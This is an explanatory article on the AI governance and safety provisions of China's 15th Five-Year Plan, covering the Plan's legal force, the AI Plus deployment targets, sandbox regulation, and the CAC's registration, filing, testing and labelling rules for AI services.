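# AI governance and safety provisions in China's 15th Five-Year Plan

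## What is a Five-Year Plan, and what force does it have?

China's 15th Five-Year Plan is its national policy programme for 2026 to 2030. Its full title is the Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan for National Economic and Social Development, and it covers most of what the Chinese state does, from grain stores and high-speed rail to the armed forces. One of its central goals is to spread artificial intelligence (AI) through the economy. It also contains a short set of provisions on AI laws, ethical guidelines, algorithm registration, security assessment and risk management. The national legislature votes on the Plan, but it is not a law, which affects how much weight those provisions carry.

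China has drawn up such plans since 1953. The first ones followed the Soviet model, with quotas for steel and cattle. MERICS, a research institute in Berlin that studies China, dates the move away from that model to the 9th plan in the 1990s, after the Communist Party had adopted the "socialist market economy". It describes today's plan as a strategic guide and a way for the party leadership to coordinate very many separate decisions. The Plan's opening lines fit that description. The stated purposes in EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, are to set out the state's strategic intentions, to identify the priorities of government work, and to guide and regulate the conduct of "social actors", a term wide enough to include companies.

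### From party proposal to published text

The party's Central Committee issues Recommendations for a Five-Year Plan, the State Council (China's cabinet) turns them into a full Outline, and the National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, approves it. Zheng Shanjie, who heads the planning ministry, described this sequence in an April 2025 speech, *关于《中华人民共和国国家发展规划法（草案）》的说明*, the official explanation of a new law on planning. The legislature's gazette carries the speech alongside Li (2026).

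The Central Committee issued its Recommendations for the 15th Plan in October 2025. The State Council submitted the draft Outline to the NPC on 5 March 2026, at the start of the annual session. Delegates examined it together with the draft planning law, according to Xinhua's *Top legislature reviews draft law on national development planning* (2026). They approved the Outline on 12 March, with 2,762 of 2,878 delegates present according to China Information News (2026), and the full text came out on 13 March. Some accounts wrongly give 13 March as the date of adoption. The dates are easy to confuse because reports of the vote, such as Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026), are dated 13 March but describe a vote held "on Thursday", the 12th.

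The draft that delegates received, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026—2030年）规划纲要* (2026), is still in circulation and looks much like the final version. It also ends with Part 18 and Chapter 62, and its statement of purpose is the same. Anyone quoting a clause should therefore check it against the adopted text in the gazette, the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026).

The Plan has 18 parts and 62 chapters. Part One describes the conditions China faces and sets the main objectives. The next sixteen parts each cover a field of policy, including industry, science, the digital economy, the domestic market, defence, the legal system, and Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Part Eighteen covers implementation. Most of the AI material is in Part Four, on "Digital China", which has one chapter on computing power, algorithms and data, one on applying AI, and one, Chapter 14, on governance.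 Shorter passages on AI appear elsewhere, including in the chapters on research and foreign policy.

### Why the Plan is not a regulation

In form, the Plan is a programme that the legislature has endorsed. According to the official account of the closing session in China Information News, the NPC "approved" the Plan along with the government's annual work report. It "passed" an environmental code, a law on ethnic unity and the planning law, and President Xi Jinping signed orders to promulgate these three laws but not the Plan.

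Chapter 14 is also not written like a regulation, which would identify who must do something, what they must do and what happens if they fail. It calls for improving algorithm registration (the duty to file details of certain algorithms with a regulator), but it does not state which companies must file, by when, or with what penalty. Those details come from separate rules, so a company that complied with every existing rule would not break the law by ignoring Chapter 14.

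The Plan is meant to "regulate the conduct of social actors", and the new planning law repeats the phrase. *Law on National Development Plans* (Wei, 2026) compares the law's three drafts with the adopted text and shows that the drafters widened the wording from "business entities" to "social actors" by the final version. But no article attaches a duty to the phrase, and the only article on liability, Article 35, concerns state personnel who abuse their power, neglect their duties or show favouritism in planning work.

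Officials, by contrast, have both obligations and incentives to follow the Plan under the planning law. Article 26 requires regions and departments to make policies that conform to the Plan's directions for industry. Article 27 gives the Plan's major tasks, policy measures and projects priority for central government funding. Article 34 makes progress on the Plan an "important reference" in evaluating the performance of regions and departments. Officials who want funding or promotion therefore have good reason to take even a vague line in the Plan seriously.

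The Plan affects companies indirectly. Under Chapter 62, financial policy is to support the Plan's priority fields, and its major projects are to get faster approval and priority access to land. An AI developer may gain or lose a great deal from these policies even if it has no legal duty under the Plan.

### What the planning law adds

Chapter 62 opens by citing the National Development Planning Law, which some translators call the Law on National Development Plans. The NPC passed the law on 12 March 2026, the same day it approved the Plan. Hubei Daily (2026) printed the full text with Presidential Order No. 72, which put the law into force on publication, and Caixin's *China Enacts Law to Codify National Development Planning* (2026) also gives 12 March as the effective date. The drafts had left the effective date blank, and the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee decided on immediate effect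 in the last two days before the vote.

The law has six chapters and 38 articles, and most of it codifies what the party and government already did. Wei's *What to look out for at this year's meeting of China's legislature* described it beforehand as the first Chinese statute to record the existing process for making and implementing the plans. The law took effect on the day of the vote, too late to govern the drafting of the 15th Plan, but it does govern the Plan's execution, where it matters in three ways.

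First, Article 4 ranks the national plan above all other government plans, so a ministry's plan for its own sector or a province's five-year plan has to fit it. Second, the State Council cannot change the Plan before 2030 on its own. It must propose an adjustment, get the party leadership's agreement and then win approval from the NPC Standing Committee, the smaller body that legislates between annual sessions. Third, under Article 22, the planning ministry and other departments draft "implementation opinions" for the whole Plan, and each region and department then sets its own measures. The law also provides for monitoring and a mid-term evaluation.

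Chinese planning experts have made larger claims for the law. In China City News (2026), Zhang Huiqiang, of a state research centre on urban development, said that it ended a long period in which the plans' legal status was vague, and gave them unshakeable legal support. That is fair for relations within the state. Zheng had told legislators that plan targets and policy tools sometimes did not match, and the law gives the planning ministry a firmer basis for bringing other departments into line. But it does not turn the Plan's text into rules that a regulator could enforce against a company.

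### Binding and expected indicators

The Plan's numerical targets are either binding (约束性) or expected (预期性) indicators. Governments must meet the binding ones, while the expected ones depend mainly on the market, though policy should encourage them. Under Chapter 62, the state assigns responsibility for binding indicators to particular regions and departments, and tries to create favourable policies, institutions and laws for expected ones.

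The table of main indicators in the NPC Standing Committee text has 20 entries, 8 binding and 12 expected. The binding ones include a 17 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP over the five years and a rise in average schooling among working-age people from 11.3 to 11.7 years. The expected ones include economic growth and an increase in research spending of more than 7 percent a year.

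None of the 20 indicators measures AI use or AI safety. The closest is an expected indicator, the share of GDP that comes from core digital industries, which should rise from 10.5 to 12.5 percent by 2030. One heading in the table contains the word *anquan* (安全), which can mean safety or security. Here it means security of supply, since the two indicators under it are grain and energy production.

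A province that misses its carbon target has visibly failed. The AI governance provisions have no comparable number, so anyone judging whether a ministry has been slow to write AI rules has to look at which documents it has issued and what they contain.

### The state bodies and their instruments

The Plan creates no duties for companies, so any such duties must come from other documents. In China, a document's force depends heavily on who issued it and in what form.

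The NPC and its Standing Committee make laws. The State Council issues regulations, drafts many of the laws and is responsible for carrying out the Plan. Under it, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry that Zheng heads, writes the Plan and coordinates its execution. The main regulator of AI services is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees online content, data and AI services open to the public. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and much of the work on technical standards, and the Ministry of Science and Technology runs research programmes and plays a large part in research ethics.

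Only some agencies may issue binding rules. NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature, lists them in *NPC 2023* (2023): cabinet-level ministries and commissions, agencies directly under the State Council that have regulatory authority and, under a change to the Legislation Law that year, other bodies that a national law designates. Its example of the last group is the State Cryptography Administration, which is really a party body. The CAC also has a party role, as the office of a party commission on cyberspace.

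| Instrument | Who issues it | Effect on an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Law (法律) | NPC or its Standing Committee | Creates duties, and can carry the full range of penalties |
| Administrative regulation (行政法规) | State Council | Creates duties and most penalties, within the limits of the laws |
| Departmental rule (部门规章) | Ministries, the CAC and other authorised agencies | Creates duties, but by itself supports only warnings, public criticism and capped fines |
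| Standard (标准) | National standards authorities, often with a ministry | Binds if mandatory; a recommended standard gains force when a rule or contract relies on it |
| Policy opinion (意见) | Party leadership, State Council or ministries | Directs officials; creates no duty for the company by itself |

The Plan has no place of its own in this hierarchy. The body at the top approves it, but its effect on a company is closest to that of a policy opinion, at the bottom. When the Plan calls for improving some AI system, the practical effect depends on the instrument that follows. A departmental rule from the CAC would change what companies must do, while another opinion would mostly change what officials work on.

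### Reading the verbs

Chinese policy documents use a fairly stable set of verbs that roughly indicate how far along a measure is. English translations tend to obscure the differences between them, so the Chinese text is worth checking.

"Improve" usually translates *wanshan* (完善) or *jianquan* (健全), which both indicate that something already exists. Chapter 14 uses *jianquan* for algorithm registration and for security assessment, a check that certain services must undergo, usually before release. The CAC already runs both. "Establish" (*jianli*, 建立) and "build" (*goujian*, 构建) indicate something new, such as the system for the reasonable use of AI training data in Chapter 12.

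Other words in front of "establish" weaken the commitment. The plan uses "promote the establishment of" (*tuidong jianli*, 推动建立) for lifecycle risk management, which means managing an AI system's risks from design to retirement. This phrase commits the government to working toward that goal, but leaves open whether a finished risk-management system will exist by 2030. "Explore establishing" (*tansuo jianli*, 探索建立) is weaker still and indicates that the leadership has not settled the question. Chapter 14 uses it for the ownership of AI-generated material and for how responsibility is divided among developers, operators and users.

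The verb "formulate" (*zhiding*, 制定), followed by the name of a document, is at the firm end of the scale. For instance, Chapter 17 commits the government to formulating a regulation on the unified national market. Chapter 14 does not use this wording for any AI law or regulation.

These are drafting habits, and the planning law defines none of the terms. The common pairing "establish and improve" (*jianli jianquan*, 建立健全), which Chapter 12 uses for the evaluation of AI models' capabilities, does not show whether the system exists yet. A single verb also often governs a whole list. The same *jianquan* covers registration, security assessment and "transparency management", but the three may not be equally developed. Judging how developed each one is requires looking at the rules already in force.

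## How does the plan balance AI deployment with regulation?

The Plan's governance provisions, in Chapter 14, come after two chapters on building and deploying AI. Deployment gets more space and firmer verbs than governance, and it is supported by state purchasing. One of the Plan's guiding principles is to pursue development and *anquan* (security in a broad sense that includes the economy and the political order) together. However, no clause specifies what officials should do when faster deployment would mean more risk. Chapter 5 partly addresses this with two methods of regulation that let companies start before the rules are complete.

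### Computing power, algorithms and data

Chapter 12 covers the inputs to AI, including computing power. The government is to expand clusters of data centres at national hubs, study whether to build ultra-large ones, and monitor and schedule computing capacity across the country. It can also buy computing services and support leasing, partly to lower costs for small firms.

Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, connects these measures to US export controls on advanced chips. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum of specialists published at Stanford University, she argues that the state can do little more to speed up chip development but can get more work out of the chips China already has. She reads "orderly" in the passage on new data centres as a warning to local officials not to build them without enough demand or electricity.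 Chapter 12 therefore limits some deployment, but to prevent waste rather than for safety reasons.

The priorities for algorithms include more efficient training, robots, and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Developers are to work on general-purpose and industry-specific models at the same time. The government is to compile a national data inventory and build datasets for energy, transport, manufacturing, education, health and finance.

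The chapter also promotes hardware and software that are "self-reliant and controllable" (*zizhu kekong*, 自主可控), a phrase that concerns dependence on foreign suppliers, not human control over AI. Charles Sun of Yale, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, describes how this preference influences companies without a legal requirement. The Ministry of Finance has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products when agencies compare bids, and energy subsidies have reportedly halved the power costs of some data centres that run Chinese AI chips. Zhipu AI, a model developer, adapted its models to Chinese chips before the Plan was final.

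### The six fields of AI Plus

Under Chapter 13, the government is to "fully implement" AI Plus, the state initiative to apply AI across the economy and society. Box 10 of the Plan lists AI uses in six fields, and the table gives one from each.

| Field | A use listed in Box 10 |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large models for scientific research |
| Industry | Forecasts of how much power new energy sources will produce |
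| Consumption | Phones and computers with built-in AI |
| Public welfare | Help with diagnosis in local clinics |
| Governance | Supervision of workplace safety |
| Global cooperation | An international centre for cooperation on AI applications |

Box 10 condenses *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the AI Plus Opinions, which the State Council published on 26 August 2025. The name recalls "Internet Plus", a 2015 strategy in which AI was only the eleventh item. According to Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, Internet Plus mostly connected people to existing goods and services, such as taxis and restaurant meals. AI Plus has the larger aim of changing how people do research, run factories, teach and govern.

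Under the Opinions, China should integrate AI broadly and deeply with the six fields by 2027, and the uptake of new smart devices and agents should exceed 70 percent. By 2030, uptake should exceed 90 percent and the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth. By 2035, China should have become an intelligent society, a term the Opinions leave vague. The NDRC coordinates the work, and regions and departments adapt it to their own conditions.

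Sector plans add further goals. The manufacturing plan, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre), includes the selection of 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

### What the 90 percent target measures

In the Chinese original of the Opinions, the 90 percent target for 2030 refers to the *pujilü* (普及率), or rate of uptake, of "new-generation smart terminals, agents and other applications". The text does not support some accounts' claim that China wants AI in 90 percent of its economy by then. The State Council's examples of smart terminals include AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots, smart home devices and wearables. China could therefore get close to the target through phone sales, with rather little change in its factories.

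The Opinions also do not specify whether the percentage refers to people, households, companies or devices in use. Geopolitechs assumes it refers to people, and compares the expected spread of AI to that of mobile payments between 2015 and 2018. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody can check whether the government has met the target until it publishes a definition.

Neither figure appears in the Plan's three digital chapters, Box 10 or table of main indicators. The targets in the Opinions still apply, but the legislature has not endorsed them as goals of the Plan.

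*China's next five-year bet on AI*, an article by Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS from before the Plan's adoption, treats the percentages as signals to officials and firms of where the central government wants effort to go. The municipality of Chongqing's AI Plus action plan of December 2025 set targets of over 70 percent by 2026, a year ahead of the national date, and over 80 percent by 2027. Its AI development plan for 2026 to 2030, issued in July 2026, repeats the national figure of over 90 percent by 2030, making it a goal for local officials even though the Plan leaves it out.

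The Plan's target of raising core digital industries from 10.5 to 12.5 percent of GDP is a poor measure of AI use. These industries include telecommunications, cloud computing, chips and software, so their share could rise even if other industries barely increased their use of AI. The measure would also miss some of the gains AI Plus is meant to produce, because if a steel mill uses AI to cut its costs, the gain is counted under steel.

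NDRC head Zheng Shanjie has cited a projection that AI-related industries will produce more than 10 trillion yuan of output by 2030, but this too measures the size of an industry. Arcesati suggests productivity per worker in each industry as a better test, since it would show whether the people and firms that adopt AI benefit from it.

### General AI and open-source models

Chapter 12 includes the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径, roughly "explore paths for developing general AI". EUCLERA's translation has "actively exploring", but "actively" is not in the gazette's Chinese text. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the Plan the first consequential national policy document to mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Many US policymakers see a race to AGI, so they have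 a strong interest in what Beijing means by the phrase.

Specialists disagree about how to translate *tongyong* (通用), which can mean "general" or "general-purpose". In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute reads the phrase as a reference to AGI. Johanna Costigan, an independent writer and one of the forum's editors, reads it as general-purpose AI, emphasising the range of uses rather than human-like intelligence. She adds that the government's 2026 work report omits the subject, which suggests a longer-term goal. Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, accepts AGI as a possible translation in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), but warns that the Chinese term may not carry the same associations.

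The text gives some support to both readings. The next sentence of Chapter 12 uses *tongyong* for general-purpose models, which companies already sell, and this favours Costigan. But planners would have little need to explore paths to something that already exists. Box 8, on frontier research, also lists building a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" (类脑通用智能系统) among its goals for brain science. Planners therefore seem to have in mind something beyond current products. Neither passage contains a date or a definition, though, so they are poor evidence that China has joined a race to AGI.

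The plan also supports open-source AI. Open-source or open-weight models are ones that other people can download, run and modify. Chapter 13 includes the development of an open-source system, and Box 10 adds a technical system and developer community open to the world. The State Council's Opinions give more practical detail. For example, universities may count contributions to open-source projects towards students' credits and staff evaluations.

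Companies also have commercial reasons to release open models. Sun argues that when computing power is scarce, a company such as DeepSeek can sensibly give its models away and compete on efficiency. Although the Plan supports open models, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics notes in the DigiChina forum that it leaves companies such as Alibaba free to keep theirs closed.

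Open release creates a problem for regulators because a company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas it can correct or withdraw a service it runs itself. The Plan's passages on open source attach no safety condition to release.

### Sandbox and trigger-based regulation

Chapter 5, on new industries, promises them quick and convenient market access. It also commits the government to "explore" sandbox and trigger-based regulation and to advance legislation on intelligent driving.

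In a sandbox, a regulator lets companies test a product within set limits, such as in one district or for a fixed period, and develops the rules as results come in. Under trigger-based regulation, companies can proceed first, and the regulator intervenes only once a concrete risk appears. The Plan does not define either term or list any triggers.

Driverless cars show why some products need a sandbox. *China's Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, by Zhang, Zhu and Xu, explains that national laws such as the Road Traffic Safety Law still mostly assume conventional driving. The law does not clearly settle who is driving a driverless car or who pays after a crash, so the state has to act before a company can put one on the road.

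Chinese authorities have balanced AI deployment with regulation in stages. Beijing has developed policies on autonomous driving since 2015. *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing* (Yu, Zhu and Zheng, 2024) argues that a national law would be premature and that local legislation can supply the experience for one. Central departments have also run trials. In April 2022, China Daily reported that five of them had released a trial plan for a car sandbox. Under the plan, companies could spend up to 24 months testing functions such as autonomous driving and remote software updates in vehicles already in mass production.

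Lessons from local trials then inform national standards. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) finds this pattern in both autonomous driving and financial AI. For autonomous driving, the legislation promised in Chapter 5 would be the final step.

Trigger-based regulation would suit a product such as a driver-assistance feature that the law already allows. Regulators might let carmakers sell it widely and restrict it after several similar crashes. A sandbox limits how many people face a risk before anyone understands it, while trigger-based regulation depends on somebody noticing the harm.

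In the DigiChina forum, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, defends both waiting for concrete risks before regulating and using sandboxes. She argues that law supports Chinese innovation much as infrastructure does, though many observers consider it irrelevant or a brake. Waiting spares regulators from writing comprehensive rules for every technology in advance, and she credits this tolerance with helping China's early internet companies grow. Sandboxes instead create a legal path for products that could not otherwise leave the laboratory.

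Zhang's main evidence is the spread of robotaxis. They operate in more than 20 Chinese cities, while US authorities have so far allowed commercial service in only six, although companies such as Waymo began testing years earlier. Zhang attributes the difference to China's hierarchical political system, which can quickly coordinate legislation, permits and local trials once the government decides that an industry is strategic.

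Zhang concedes that regulators who hold back for years and then intervene hard can frighten investors and entrepreneurs, as they did in China's earlier crackdown on technology companies. She also accepts that slower, more decentralised systems can protect liberty and public safety better. Zhang (2024) had earlier given a stronger warning about the danger to the public, arguing that lenient regulation could fall behind the technology and lead to accidents or even disasters.

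The robotaxi comparison supports Zhang's claim about speed, but the number of cities doesn't measure how safe the cars are. Measuring safety would require crash rates for comparable roads and distances. Another weakness of trigger-based regulation is that, as Zhang writes, the state often waits until problems are "highly visible, systematic, and politically salient". Waiting may be acceptable when harm starts small and people notice it, but it is much less acceptable when the harm is hard to see, as with a biased scoring system, or when the first failure could be very large.

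### Where deployment and safety pull apart

Safety rules can help deployment. Companies need rules on liability and insurance before they can run driverless cars commercially, and hospitals may be more willing to use diagnostic software that has been tested. But the Plan and the Opinions also create situations in which officials have to choose between deployment and safety.

The State Council wants uptake of smart devices and agents to pass 70 percent by 2027. The Plan's commitment to lifecycle risk management is weak and has no deadline before 2030. Even if the government fully met both commitments, agents could be in very wide use before the system for managing their risks existed.

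Local targets make the imbalance worse. Chongqing's AI development plan sets numerical targets for the uptake of devices and agents and for the size of the city's core AI industries, which should exceed 250 billion yuan by 2030. Its headline safety goal is that governance and regulation should be "basically" sound. Superiors can see when an official misses the uptake target, but an official could probably claim to have met the safety goal whatever happened. Since the planning law makes progress on the national plan a factor in evaluating officials, this difference is likely to affect what they work on.

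The Plan is more cautious in some fields than in others. It describes the use of AI in diagnosis and health management as "orderly", and the introduction of large models in government as "safe, prudent and orderly". For industry the usual verb is "accelerate", even for the control of power systems, where a serious error could cut off electricity to a large area. Power companies may well have strict safety rules of their own, but the caution in the Plan's wording does not match the size of the possible harm.

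The Opinions also call for both caution and leniency. They list hallucinations (false output that a model presents as fact), algorithmic bias and the difficulty of explaining a model's behaviour as risks to prevent, and they provide for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But they also encourage tolerance for errors in trials of new applications, and call on departments to "optimise" security assessment and filing, which a regulator could read as making the checks either more thorough or quicker.

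### The state as regulator and user

The Chinese state regulates AI and also uses it to govern. Under Chapter 13, departments are to use AI to work out what services people need and to handle their paperwork from start to finish. Box 10 adds market supervision, disaster relief, the management of public order and the maintenance of cyberspace. The chapter also covers the use of AI in "*anquan* governance" to improve early warning, command and rapid response. Here *anquan* means public safety and security, not the safety of AI itself.

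The State Council's Opinions are more explicit about policing and online control. They cover the use of AI for public security warnings and for "maintaining and shaping national security". Online, AI is to identify information precisely, assess situations in advance and deal with risks in real time. According to Arcesati, the party also hopes to use AI to predict crime and protests.

Chapter 52 of the Plan also continues the "Qinglang" (roughly "clear and bright") campaigns. Mei Danowski, co-founder of the research group Natto Thoughts, explains in the DigiChina forum that the campaigns began in 2016 and target misinformation, online abuse and other content that regulators disapprove of.

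The CAC has a conflict of interest because it oversees both AI services and online content, and so has a use for some of the technology it regulates. The official concept of security includes the security of the political system, which Chapter 51 lists first among national security tasks. A tool that helps police stop a protest before it starts could therefore count as a success for AI Plus, while the people under surveillance would consider it harmful.

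Chapter 14 does little to limit the government's own use of AI. Its provisions on AI refer to developers, operators and users, and its provisions on platforms refer to companies. It sets no specific limits on AI in policing and names no independent body to check government systems. Other Chinese laws may restrict some government uses of AI, but the Plan does not propose to strengthen those laws for that purpose.

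### How analysts read the balance

Concordia AI sees mostly continuity. Many of the Plan's phrases on development match the AI Plus Opinions almost word for word, and the safety provisions follow signals that Xi Jinping gave in 2025. A comparison of the two texts supports this, as the passages on efficient training, model evaluation and AI in government services, for instance, are very close. The larger change is from the previous Five-Year Plan, which treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research. Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the new Plan and six in the old one. Concordia AI counts 30 in the new one, so their methods must differ, but AI has clearly become far more prominent.

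Chorzempa also compares the Plan with the US AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. He finds that the two governments have a lot in common, although people often contrast an American race to AGI, led by companies with closed models, with a Chinese effort to spread open ones. Both governments treat AI as central to strategic competition, want to speed up its development and use, and favour open-source models despite the safety risks.

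Chorzempa sees the role of the state as the main difference between the US and Chinese plans. The US plan relies largely on deregulation, while China's government is to build computing networks, create a national data market and reduce dependence on American technology. Zhang's account complicates this contrast, because trigger-based regulation would let a government intervene heavily to build an industry and still regulate it lightly at first.

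Other analysts emphasise restraint. Costigan thinks Beijing has acknowledged general AI as a worthwhile goal without making the country's future depend on it. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* (2026) finds that broad deployment takes priority over an exclusive focus on frontier research. In the Caixin commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, Chen (2026) calls the Plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had produced seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models that March. A summary published with the commentary links this caution to fears about jobs.

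"Subdued" fairly describes the phrase on general AI and is consistent with the absence of the 90 percent figure. It is a less apt description of Chapter 13, where the aim is to seize the "commanding heights" (制高点) of AI's use in industry. Restraint about general AI does not imply restraint about deployment, which is the subject of most of the Plan's AI content.

Arcesati has the opposite worry, that Beijing expects too much of AI. She describes a "techno-solutionist" mindset in which AI will help with an ageing population, weak consumption and climate change. But local governments short of money are joining AI Plus, many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit, and rigid state bodies may find it hard to change how they work. If she is right, many of the harms from AI Plus could come from fairly ordinary systems, because officials who need to show rising uptake install them where they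 do not work well.

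## Which existing AI rules does the plan build on?

In Chapter 14, the government promises to improve algorithm registration and security assessment, which are already mandatory for companies. They are based on four sets of departmental rules that the CAC issued with other ministries between the end of 2021 and March 2025. The rules cover recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis (media that software generates or alters, including deepfakes), generative AI services, and labels on AI-generated content. In *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, Concordia AI interprets much of the Plan's governance content as consolidating these systems.

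### The four sets of rules

The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and apply to software that decides what people see online, such as short-video feeds, search rankings and shopping suggestions. They also cover dispatch systems, such as those that assign orders to delivery riders. Companies must tell users that they use an algorithm, explain its basic principles and offer a way to turn personalisation off. They may not use a customer's habits to charge that person an unreasonably different price.

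Some of these companies must also register their algorithms and carry out a security assessment. According to the law firm Han Kun's survey, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), these duties apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". The phrase, which recurs throughout Chinese internet regulation, refers to services that let the public express itself or that could move many people to act. In practice, regulators interpret it broadly enough to include most chatbots open to the public.

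The deep synthesis rules followed in January 2023. They cover text, voices, music, images and virtual people that software generates or edits. Providers must verify users' identities, review content and manage their training data. If a tool edits someone's face or voice, the provider must prompt the user to inform that person and get their separate consent. "Technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind other companies' apps, must also register.

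The Interim Measures on generative AI have applied since 15 August 2023 to services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in China. Providers must use lawfully sourced training data, respect intellectual property and take steps against discrimination. They are also responsible for their models' output, which must uphold "core socialist values" and may not, for example, incite subversion. If a service is likely to influence public opinion, the provider must register its algorithm and complete a security assessment.

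The labelling rules, in force since September 2025, distinguish two kinds of label. An explicit label is something a person can see or hear, such as a line of text or a spoken notice. An implicit label is data inside the file that identifies the content as AI-generated and records the service provider and a reference number. Social media platforms must check for this data and tell viewers that a post is AI-generated if they find it, possibly AI-generated if only the uploader has declared it, or suspected of being AI-generated if they find other traces. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

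The CAC leads on all four, but it shares enforcement with other agencies.

| Rules | Issued by | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | CAC and the industry, police and market regulators | Warnings; for serious cases or refusal to correct, a halt to updates and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Deep synthesis | CAC and the industry and police ministries | Suspension of updates or new accounts where risks are high; otherwise penalties under other laws |
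| Generative AI services | CAC and six other bodies | Penalties under other laws; where those are silent, warnings and suspension of the service |
| Labelling | CAC and the industry, police and broadcasting authorities | Penalties under other laws |

A fine of 100,000 yuan (about 14,000 US dollars) is small for a large technology company. Removal from the app stores or an order to suspend the service would do far more harm. Other laws allow heavier fines, including the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force from January 2026.

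Most changes in 2026 have come from additional rules and wider use of existing ones. In July the CAC consulted for a second time on revising the Internet Information Services Measures, which date from 2000. According to CCTV News's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), the draft would require a security assessment from services that can influence opinion or mobilise people. It would also create a blacklist of serious offenders, whom regulators could ban from the industry.

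The Measures would raise the legal rank of the existing duty to carry out an assessment, because they are an administrative regulation, one level above the departmental rules that now govern AI services. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told CCTV that the blacklist would make it harder for offenders to resume business through a new shell company.

### Launching a public chatbot

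A company that wants to offer the public in China a chatbot built on a fine-tuned language model must complete two procedures, which Chinese lawyers call "dual filing". According to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the company registers its algorithm with the central CAC and files the generative AI service through the CAC's provincial office. A recommendation feed with no generative function needs only the algorithm registration.

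A company registers its algorithm through the CAC's online system within ten working days after the service starts. It enters its name, the type of service, the field of application and the type of algorithm, and adds a self-assessment report and a description for publication. The authorities then have 30 working days to register a complete application, and the company must display its registration number. On paper, this is a notification, since the service may already be running when the company files.

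The generative AI filing is closer to a licence because, in practice, a company needs to complete it before opening its chatbot to the public, although the Interim Measures do not use that word. The application contains a security assessment report, the user agreement, the training-data labelling instructions, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provincial office reviews the material and can test the model itself before the case goes to the national CAC.

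If the company had instead connected its chatbot to another firm's filed model, it would have needed only a simpler registration with the local CAC office. According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a company that sells filing services, the requirement depends on who controls the model. Firms must file if they develop, fine-tune or independently deploy a model, but only register if they call a filed model directly. So a start-up that downloads open weights and runs them on its own servers must file, even if it hasn't changed the model.

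#### The data checks and the test questions

The detailed tests come from a technical standard. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee overseen by the CAC, wrote the first version, the *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services*. MoFo, a law firm that lists Chinese AI instruments, dates it to 29 February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025 and largely kept its design. The "T" means the standard is recommended, but a company that ignored it would have little chance of completing the filing. The 2024 document sets the following thresholds.

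| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

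The company must first sample each source of training data before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or harmful. It must sample the data again after collecting it. It must also keep records of where the data came from, check for intellectual property infringements and have a legal basis for using personal information.

Next, the company tests the model's answers, for which it needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates core socialist values or is otherwise prohibited, such as incitement to subversion, the promotion of terrorism, and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, sex or health. The rest cover commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in services where accuracy is especially important.

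The company draws 1,000 questions from this bank, and its model passes if no more than 100 of the answers are unacceptable. The two refusal tests are stricter. In one, the model may answer at most 15 of 300 questions that it should refuse.

The easiest way to pass the other tests is to refuse anything sensitive, so the last test limits refusals. The model must answer questions on topics such as China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, and it may refuse no more than 15 out of 300. A chatbot that changes the subject whenever Chinese politics comes up would fail, so its developer has to train it to give acceptable answers, which takes more work than a keyword filter.

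These tests measure whether the model gives the right kind of answer when tested. A company writes many of the questions and can commission its own assessment, so it has some opportunity to train the model to pass. Officials also check the model with questions the company has not seen, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

#### Labels and duties after release

The company has to add labels before the launch. For a text chatbot, a visible notice in the text or around the conversation is enough. If users can export pictures or audio, the files need a visible or audible label as well as the hidden data. A user may ask for a version without the visible label, but the provider must then state the user's responsibilities and keep records for at least six months.

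The CAC's notice of 20 November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, also requires applications already on the market to show users the name and number of the filed or registered model they use, either prominently or on the product details page.

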